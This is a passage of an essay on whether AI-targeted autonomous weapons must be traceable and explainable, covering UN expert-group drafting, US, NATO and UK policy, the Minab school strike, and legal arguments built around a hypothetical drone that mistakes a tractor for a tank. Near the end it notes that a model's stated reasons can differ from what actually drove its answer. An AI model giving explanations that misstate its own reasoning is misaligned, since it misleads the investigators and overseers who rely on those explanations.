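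Delegates at the UN talks argued over how realistic tests should be. Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the circumstances of use, and Utrecht University, an observer, proposed testing in "representative and anticipated" environments. Britain pointed out that a state might not need simulations if it could establish the weapon's performance in other ways. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by a coalition of campaign groups, warned that realistic simulations can indicate behaviour only for simpler, deterministic weapons. The warning is sound for complicated weapons, but determinism does not make a weapon easy to test. A detector with frozen weights is deterministic, yet nobody can run it on more than a tiny fraction of the images it might encounter.

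Tracing can help testers decide what to test. If an attribution or a chance failure suggests that a detector responds to long shapes, they can collect pictures of tractors with pipes, lorries with ladders and trailers with timber, and run separate trials on each. If they learn that a detector responds to mud rather than turrets, they can reject it without another trial. They still need trials, though, because knowing that a detector mistakes pipes for gun barrels doesn't show how often it will do so, and an attribution that misses the pipes could falsely reassure them.

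### American, NATO and British rules

In January 2023, the US Department of Defense reissued its policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and added a requirement for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". As written, this is more demanding than the department's ethical principle of traceability, which calls for staff to have an appropriate understanding. But the directive's wording doesn't specify what people must be able to explain. A manufacturer could tell the relevant personnel where the training pictures came from and how detectors work in general, and still have no explanation for the tractor's 0.71. An outside investigator would probably not count as relevant personnel.

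The 2023 version is more concrete about testing. Weapons must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If machine learning changes how a system operates, it must be tested again, a rule that would cover drones that retrain themselves on their own mistakes. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement when the need is urgent. The directive binds the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it.

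NATO created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to turn its principles into practical checks, starting with a certification standard for new projects. The board is a forum for members and is not an inspectorate. In Britain, a 2024 Ministry of Defence policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, makes named senior officers responsible for how their parts of the organisation use AI, which at least gives an investigator someone to question. In 2026 the US congressional watchdog examined the Pentagon's AI projects and found that some written rules were not being followed.

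### How traceability left the UN text and came back

The GGE on LAWS began work in 2024 on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised. Earlier versions included wording on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in Box III, which covers limits on using the weapons. The version of 18 December 2025 no longer contains any of this wording.

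The December draft relied on other duties. According to the GGE on LAWS, states may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law of war requires. They should test their weapons, train the operators and provide understandable controls. They must also have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations of the law.

These duties don't require a weapon's decisions to be traceable. Anticipating a weapon's effects requires the weapon to be predictable, which it can be without being traceable. The duty to investigate doesn't include a duty to keep records, so a state could set up an excellent investigation unit and still send out drones that save no data. Because the investigation is "internal", it is also left to the side that carried out the attack.

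*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in an online meeting in January complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to put the four concepts back in Box III, or else in the part on testing.

By July 2026 the four concepts had returned in a new draft, in a paragraph that required them "with respect to the operation and functioning" of the weapons. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed the paragraph and urged states to keep it, because it would help put into practice the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

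### The argument over one word

On 2 September, two days before the group's deadline, delegates discussed whether the text should call for systems to be "predictable, explainable and traceable". Mexico, Spain and Peru supported these concepts, and Panama wanted the paragraph left as it was. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", which have the same weakness as NATO's "appropriately".

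Britain objected to the word "traceable". Its delegate said that in technical usage the word generally refers to the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the "decision logic" behind its outputs, rather than to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Since this is close to explainability, Britain suggested that the text mention only explainability.

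The British definition is good, but it is a reason to reject the British proposal to drop "traceable". The definition includes the life cycle and the origins of the data, which belong to a development record, and the decision logic, which is a matter of mechanism. Explainability covers the decision logic at most. Without "traceable" in the text, a state could offer a fluent explanation of the attack on the tractor without having kept the training data, the model version or the frame, and nobody could check whether the explanation was true.

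Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, made the most practical suggestion. It argued that the draft already covered predictability, reliability and explainability in other paragraphs, but hardly covered traceability. It proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations, saying that states should keep records "such as operational logs" so they could "recount and review" how the weapons functioned. This would have closed much of the gap in the December draft. But the sentence didn't mention camera frames, so a state might have complied without being able to replay anything.

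The next morning, the chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he kept the disputed concepts because they mattered to many delegations, and added text to clarify them. He also weakened the duty that introduced them, so that states would have to ensure only that the weapons' capabilities and limits "can be understood", rather than that people understood them. He cut the paragraph on investigations to its essentials to avoid interfering in states' internal matters, which left little room for a rule about logs.

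### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair's summary for a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, bases the measures to reduce risk on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood". The summary mentions neither traceability nor explainability, but it is too brief to show whether the report kept those words after the last day of negotiations. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

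The report also changed the definition of the weapons. Earlier drafts required their components to be "functionally integrated", while the final wording, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), requires only that they be "operating together". The definition still covers the tractor drone, since the chair confirmed before the report was adopted that a weapon isn't exempt just because its crew chooses the category of target.

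EJIL: Talk! argues that the looser wording could cover a network in which one sensor spots a target, another confirms it and a third machine attacks, with roles changing to suit the circumstances. People may then not know in advance which combination makes up the weapon. An auditor of a network with ten sensors, five analysis programs and four types of drone would face 200 ways to combine one of each, and testing every combination 3,000 times would take 600,000 trials. An investigator would first have to find out which combination had made the decision, so each component would need to keep a log, with its clock synchronised to the others.

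It is similarly difficult to judge which modifications need a new legal review. The draft of 3 September used the word "material" for changes that should lead to one. With hand-written code, a lawyer can ask what a change was for. After retraining, nearly every weight in a detector may be slightly different, and the detector may get worse at recognising one kind of vehicle even if its total number of correct answers stays the same. A useful check would be to run both versions on all the old test pictures and examine each one whose score crossed the threshold between versions, but this would only catch changes that affect those pictures.

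The report won't give outsiders much access either. According to the United Nations transcript of the last formal session before adoption, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. It also said that the paragraph on legal reviews applies to each state only according to its existing obligations. Other states may read the report differently, but an investigator from the side that was attacked could not rely on the report to obtain the detector's weights.

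The report is not a treaty. The states met again in November for the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group works. The conference decides by consensus, and the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, the legal news site Jurist reported. On 21 November, the states instead gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument. They will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

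### The school in Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven, a targeting system supplied by Palantir, helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many teams presumably worked in parallel. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

Maven only recommends targets, but the strike shows how far beyond a neural network an audit may have to look. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

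If the officials are right, an auditor would have to start with the database and find out when someone last checked the building's entry, and how recent the picture used for that check was. The auditor would next have to establish which version of the software was running, what it recommended, and whether it showed the user how old the information was. Then the auditor would have to find out who gave the warnings, who received them, who approved the strike, and what was on the screen at the time. Answering most of these questions requires records and witnesses. An attribution might show that the software gave great weight to the database entry, but not that the entry was wrong.

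Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Palantir and the officials could both be right. A program that correctly processes an old record will produce an outdated recommendation, and a replay would produce it again. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the program was required to flag the record's age.

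Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A supplier in that position can hand over its model's development record, but it can't replay a decision without the prompts and outputs that the military holds. As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

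## Should untraceable weapons be allowed?

No rule of the law of war explicitly forbids weapons that run on opaque AI, as Kwik and Van Engers point out in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021). People who want to ban these weapons therefore have to show that existing legal duties already exclude them, or that states should agree on a new rule. Most of the debate concerns black boxes, which are untraceable because the mechanism behind their decisions is unclear. A drone that saves no frames is untraceable because its decisions can't be replayed, and that fault is usually much easier to fix.

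### The argument from foresight

One argument for requiring traceability concerns the time before an attack. It has three premises:

1. An attack is lawful only if a person has judged it in advance.
2. Nobody can judge an attack without foreseeing what the weapon will do.
3. Nobody can foresee what a weapon will do without understanding how it reaches its decisions.

If all three are true, nobody can lawfully launch a black box.

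The first premise is well grounded. Attackers must aim only at military targets, avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take every feasible precaution. In *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Scott Sullivan of the US Military Academy argues that commanders can't meet these duties without knowing the basis for a system's output. For example, a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information the system used to identify it.

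But the person doesn't have to judge each vehicle separately. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) accepts that users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what will trigger a strike. They must instead make sure that any strike the weapon might make would be proportionate, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The crew of the tractor drone would have to judge the whole stretch of farmland for the whole flight.

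The second premise is also sound if foresight doesn't mean certainty. The law refers to expected harm and anticipated advantage. According to Kwik and Van Engers, it doesn't penalise people who acted reasonably and in good faith but had bad luck. Nor does it demand perfect accuracy.

The third premise is doubtful, because people can understand a weapon without being able to foresee its effects. People understood how the M-87 Orkan, a rocket used in the Yugoslav wars, worked, but the war crimes tribunal in The Hague regarded it as indiscriminate because nobody could aim it at specific targets in Zagreb. Landmines, which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons, are even simpler, and most states have banned the anti-personnel kind. Such a mine explodes when someone steps on it, but the soldier who laid it can't know who that will be.

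People can also foresee a weapon's effects without understanding its mechanism. Tests can show roughly how often a detector fails in similar conditions, and limits on use can give it fewer chances to fail. Suppose a detector wrongly attacks 2% of the harmless vehicles it sees. If a group of drones passes 50 such vehicles on working farmland, the crew should expect one wrongful attack. On abandoned farmland, where the drones pass only one harmless vehicle, the expected number is 0.02. To get the same result on the working farmland, engineers would have to cut the failure rate from 2% to 0.04%.

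Kwik and Van Engers concede that it would be unreasonable to expect a commander in the field to interpret the algorithm, which would take advanced technical knowledge or an expert on the spot. A commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation at hand. They want designers and reviewers to interpret the algorithm earlier and pass on their findings as instructions, such as a ban on flying over farms in the irrigation season. In their view, a failure to look for weaknesses during design left the operators of the Patriot system unaware of them before it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

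The argument from foresight therefore counts against using black-box weapons in conditions unlike those of their tests where civilians may appear, but it doesn't support banning them altogether.

The ICRC goes further in its position paper, arguing that a weapon is unlawful if its user cannot "understand, predict or explain its output", because using it would be "tantamount to blind firing". The word "or" makes this ambiguous. If failing any one of the three tests makes a weapon unlawful, the rule excludes almost every neural detector. If a weapon must fail all three, the rule still allows a black box whose behaviour people can predict from tests. The comparison with blind firing fits a drone sent to a region where nobody has tested it, but it fits less well if the crew knows how often the drone makes mistakes over similar terrain.

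### The argument from responsibility

Another argument concerns what happens after a wrongful attack:

1. States must punish serious violations of the law of war and prevent violations from happening again.
2. To do so, they need to know what caused the wrongful attack.
3. A black box hides the cause.

Few people dispute the first premise. The second runs together two duties that require different kinds of knowledge.

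To convict someone, a court mainly needs to know what that person did, intended and foresaw. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of a missile that a gust of wind blows into an apartment building. The wind is the most direct cause, but the law can still find that the person who launched the missile caused the deaths if a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. They also discuss the American case of Michael Coscia, a trader who used algorithms to manipulate a market with false orders. To establish intent, the court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for programs with this function. If he had simply asked for maximum profit and the software had learned to place false orders on its own, a conviction would have been much less likely.

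The attack on the tractor could have happened in similar ways. If an officer had ordered the manufacturer to include tractors among the targets, the order would prove intent. If a commander had read in a test report that the detector mistook pipes for gun barrels, but launched the drone anyway, the report would show what the commander knew. A court wouldn't need to know the network's mechanism in either case. If nobody had suspected a problem, discovering the mechanism afterwards would explain the attack but wouldn't show that anyone had foreseen it.

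Kwik and Van Engers worry that opacity could shield people from criminal liability by keeping them ignorant. The International Criminal Court normally requires the accused to have known that the crime would occur in the ordinary course of events. Some legal standards require only that a person knew of a risk and accepted it, but Kwik and Van Engers think that even these will not be met if the user knows nothing about how the weapon works.

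This seems too generous to the user. A commander who launches a drone over working farmland, knowing that nobody can say what it will attack, is aware of a serious risk, so the decision to launch may be blameworthy whatever happens inside the network. A commander who relied on a reassuring test report is harder to blame. An investigator would then look at the people who wrote and approved the report, and would need a development record to do so.

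To prevent another attack, however, engineers need to know what to fix. A replay and a few counterfactual tests may be enough, since they could show that the weapon would not have attacked without the pipes, even if they don't reveal how the network represents them. If nobody can find the cause, the state can still withdraw the weapon, but that is expensive and an army at war may be reluctant to do it, so being able to trace the network's mechanism is valuable here.

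A requirement to examine weapons before use could also make ignorance a weaker excuse. Salmanowitz writes that DARPA's Explainable AI programme was meant to have operators test a system in simulations, read its explanations, and then decide which tasks to give it. If the system later attacked civilians, investigators could trace responsibility to whoever had made that decision. In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, the organisation Article 36 makes a related case for a legal requirement, arguing that it would prohibit some systems outright and give reviewers a basis for examining the rest.

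### Would a readable weapon kill more civilians?

In the academic debate about NATO's principles, some defend black boxes on grounds of accuracy, secrecy and trust. The accuracy argument is the most serious. If a black box recognises targets better than a readable model, insisting on the readable one will lead to deaths that a later explanation can't undo.

The law also gives some weight to performance. The Asser Institute (2024) points out that a less capable weapon is less reliable and will make more errors. It reports that Kwik and Van Engers later proposed a guideline for balancing performance against explainability, based partly on the duty to minimise risk to civilians.

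Readable image models often scored a few points lower on accuracy in published tests, though none of those tests used military targets. But a single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, so a detector that misses fewer tanks could score higher even if it mistakes more tractors for tanks. The rate of attacks on harmless objects matters most for civilians.

Explanations can also prevent later deaths. Suppose a black box wrongly attacks 20 vehicles a month and a readable detector wrongly attacks 30. After the first month, engineers discover that half of the readable detector's mistakes involve vehicles carrying long loads. They fix this, and the detector wrongly attacks 15 vehicles a month from then on.

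| Months in service | Wrongful attacks, black box | Wrongful attacks, readable detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 75 |

The readable detector is worse for the first two months and better from the fourth. However, engineers could also add pictures of tractors to the black box's training data without knowing exactly how it had gone wrong. If this cut its mistakes to 10 a month, it would still make fewer mistakes than the readable detector. The argument from accuracy therefore depends on both the initial gap in accuracy and how much readability helps people find and fix faults. If a black box spares more civilians over its time in service, that is a strong reason to allow it.

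### Would explanations help the enemy?

The secrecy argument for allowing untraceable weapons is that spies could steal an explanation of how a weapon makes decisions, and an enemy could use it to fool the weapon. On this view, the safest option is never to write such an explanation.

This is a good reason to keep a detector's weaknesses secret, but it doesn't excuse the owner from looking for them. The owner can keep the explanation in a locked office, but every drone carries a copy of its network towards the enemy. The Russian drones that Ukrainian experts examined after the Zaporizhzhia strike contained unencrypted computers. An enemy that recovers a working network can find its weak points by experiment, and may then know about a weakness like the pipes when the owner doesn't.

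Encryption would make recovery harder, and some drones will leave nothing to recover. Even so, militaries already keep secret reports on the weaknesses of their tanks and aircraft, and in principle they could do the same with a report on a detector.

### Trust, dogs and the people at the screen

People do come to trust a black box that keeps giving the right answers, as the argument from trust holds, but this doesn't show that they should. Radiologists, for example, use such systems without being able to explain them, but they can often find out from a later biopsy whether the software was right. A crew whose drone has no video link may never learn that it hit a tractor, so a hundred launches without a complaint are weak evidence that it picks the right targets.

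In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Wood argues that explanations are valuable to the engineers who design weapons and investigate their faults, but much less so to the people who use them. Once a fully autonomous drone is in flight, nobody is there to read its explanations. An explanation written before launch would have to cover every angle, light level and object the drone might meet, which would make it too long to be useful.

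Wood also doubts that explanations help operators who supervise a weapon and can stop it. In an example Wood takes from Rudin, a classifier's heat map of the evidence that a dog was a Siberian husky looked almost the same as its heat map of the evidence that the dog was a flute. A short explanation may leave out the feature that fooled the network, while a full one takes too long to read in combat. Commanders may also come to treat explainability as a "check box" and assume that anyone with general training can supervise any explainable system.

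These are claims about how people behave, and Wood supports them with reasoning and examples rather than trials. A trial would have to measure two effects separately. Imagine that an operator reviews 100 proposed attacks, of which 90 are on real targets and 10 on civilian vehicles:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Approves attacks on real targets | 81 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
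| Approves attacks on civilian vehicles | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 86 | 90 |

In this invented case, the operator decides correctly more often with explanations but also approves three more attacks on civilians. The explanations have made the operator more willing to agree with the machine, whether or not it is right. When DARPA launched its programme in 2016, it said explanations would help soldiers to "appropriately trust" machines. Appropriate trust should raise the number in the first row and lower the number in the second. This difference could be lost in a study that reported only total accuracy.

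Wood proposes instead that people train closely with a particular system, as a handler does with a combat dog. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a good handler knows when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood can tell apart at least six kinds of sniffing by a pet dog called Buddy, but thinks a written description of them would be of little use to a stranger. An animal psychologist might explain a dog's behaviour better than its handler and still be worse at predicting it.

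The comparison with dogs is helpful for a weapon that returns to its crew. But a drone that crashes into its target never comes back, and a software update may change how later ones behave. Unlike with dogs, experience with one drone does carry over to others running the same version, which is an advantage. However, those drones also share the same faults, so if one mistakes pipes for a gun barrel, a thousand others may do the same.

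Wood also discusses the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its combat system was not opaque in principle, and Wood blames poor communication and poor teamwork between the crew and the system. The case shows that a readable system can still be part of a disaster, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless, nor does Wood claim that. Wood argues against relying on explanations during an attack, which is compatible with a rule that manufacturers must be able to trace faults in the laboratory.

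### Are people any easier to trace?

Soldiers can't fully explain their decisions either. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, draws on psychology to argue that people often invent the reasons they give. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. When asked why, they said things like "I like the Tide box", and none mentioned the word pair.

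In another experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two women in photographs and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researcher secretly gave them the picture they had rejected. They noticed only 25% of the time, and otherwise readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. People explain their choices more accurately when the real influence was noticeable and they find it plausible that it affected them.

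Such errors can kill people. In 2011, American soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with metal sickles, whom they took to be armed men building a fighting position. Kovite suggests that a week of daily attacks had primed the soldiers to see danger. They mistook sickles for weapons, much as the drone mistook irrigation pipes for one.

Human decisions aren't transparent either, and in one respect a neural network is easier to study than a soldier. An investigator can run the network on the same image a thousand times with small changes, which isn't possible with a soldier's decision to fire.

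But courts can judge a soldier without knowing what every neuron in the soldier's brain was doing. They can question the soldier, compare the answers with those of other witnesses, and punish anyone who lied or was reckless. The prospect of punishment may also make soldiers more careful. A drone can't be questioned or deterred by punishment, so investigators have to rely on its records and the people who launched it. Kovite's account of the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which killed about 40 people, shows how useful records can be. When an airman asked whether the people outside might be civilians, the airman was told that the Taliban controlled the compound and the people were therefore hostile. Anyone who reads that exchange can see that the person who replied assumed what they should have checked.

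Kovite cites the opacity of human decisions as a reason to use explainable AI rather than black boxes. If explanations worked as intended, machines might become easier to correct than people. Experiments have since shown that a model's stated reasons, like a person's, can differ from what influenced its answer, so replacing soldiers with machines that generate explanations would not automatically make decisions less opaque.

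### Three possible rules and one tractor

The first option is to ban weapons whose decisions cannot be traced. The ICRC (2022) proposes a less strict rule, which would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A crew might understand the likely effects of a drone over an empty minefield well enough to satisfy this rule without knowing how its detector works.

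A strict ban would have grounded the tractor drone, which would have saved the tractor unless the army had attacked it with something else, such as a piloted drone or artillery. The ban would be hard to enforce, because an inspector would need the network and a reliable way to tell whether anyone understood it. States might also refuse to give up black-box weapons while their enemies kept them. The ICRC sees the same reluctance as the reason anti-personnel mines persist.

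The second option is to require an "appropriate" level of explanation, as NATO does. The manufacturer of the tractor drone could have met this standard with a description of the training data and a few heat maps, and the drone would still have flown. A political declaration that the United States and other countries adopted in 2023 sets an even lower standard for explaining the model. Like the Pentagon's principle, it calls for transparent and auditable methods and documentation, and the Lieber Institute criticises it for not mentioning explainability.

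A flexible standard has some merit, because a system that shoots down missiles over the open sea needs less explanation than one that hunts vehicles near villages. But the standard would be much more useful if it listed what the owner has to keep and show. For the tractor drone, the list might include the last frames, the exact version of the network, and the results of counterfactual tests on vehicles that look like targets. An investigator could then check whether the owner had complied, which is hardly possible when the standard only asks for an "appropriate" explanation.

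The third option is to allow untraceable weapons only against certain targets and in bounded areas. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, and to ban those that target people. Earlier UN drafts, including the one from December 2025, contained the first limit, but the July 2026 draft omitted it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. If it goes back to carrying only civilians before the weapon strikes, an attack planned against a military target will hit a civilian one. A tank is much less likely to change status in this way.

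However, this limit would not have protected the tractor. The drone was supposed to attack only armoured vehicles, which are military by nature, and its detector mistook the tractor for one. Limits on place and time would have offered more protection. In its position paper, the ICRC recommends using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, and limiting the area, the duration and the number of strikes. Under such a rule, the crew could not have launched the drone if it knew that farmers were working in the fields, but it might still have done so if its information was three days old.

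| Rule | Would the drone have flown? | What would the investigator have? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ban on black boxes | No | No drone attack to investigate |
| "Appropriate" explanation | Probably | Whatever the owner thought appropriate |
| Only certain targets | Yes, because it was looking for armoured vehicles | Nothing extra |
| Only areas without civilians | No, if the crew knew about the farmers | A clear breach if it flew anyway |

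Limits on use fit the argument from foresight best, because they don't depend on understanding the network. They are also easier for outsiders to check, since people on the ground can see where a drone struck and whether civilians lived there. But they leave the argument from responsibility largely unanswered, so the rule would also have to require records good enough for a replay. These two requirements would allow some black-box weapons, though not over working farmland. They would also give engineers a reason to make detectors more readable, because a weapon whose faults they could find and fix might be approved for use in more places.

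This kind of rule has precedents. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and attack a single object and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. Landmines are a less encouraging precedent. States restricted them in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, requiring measures such as fencing, monitoring and time limits. A year later, most states decided that these restrictions weren't enough for mines triggered by people and agreed to ban them. The ICRC considers bans most successful when they come before a weapon is in use, as with blinding lasers.
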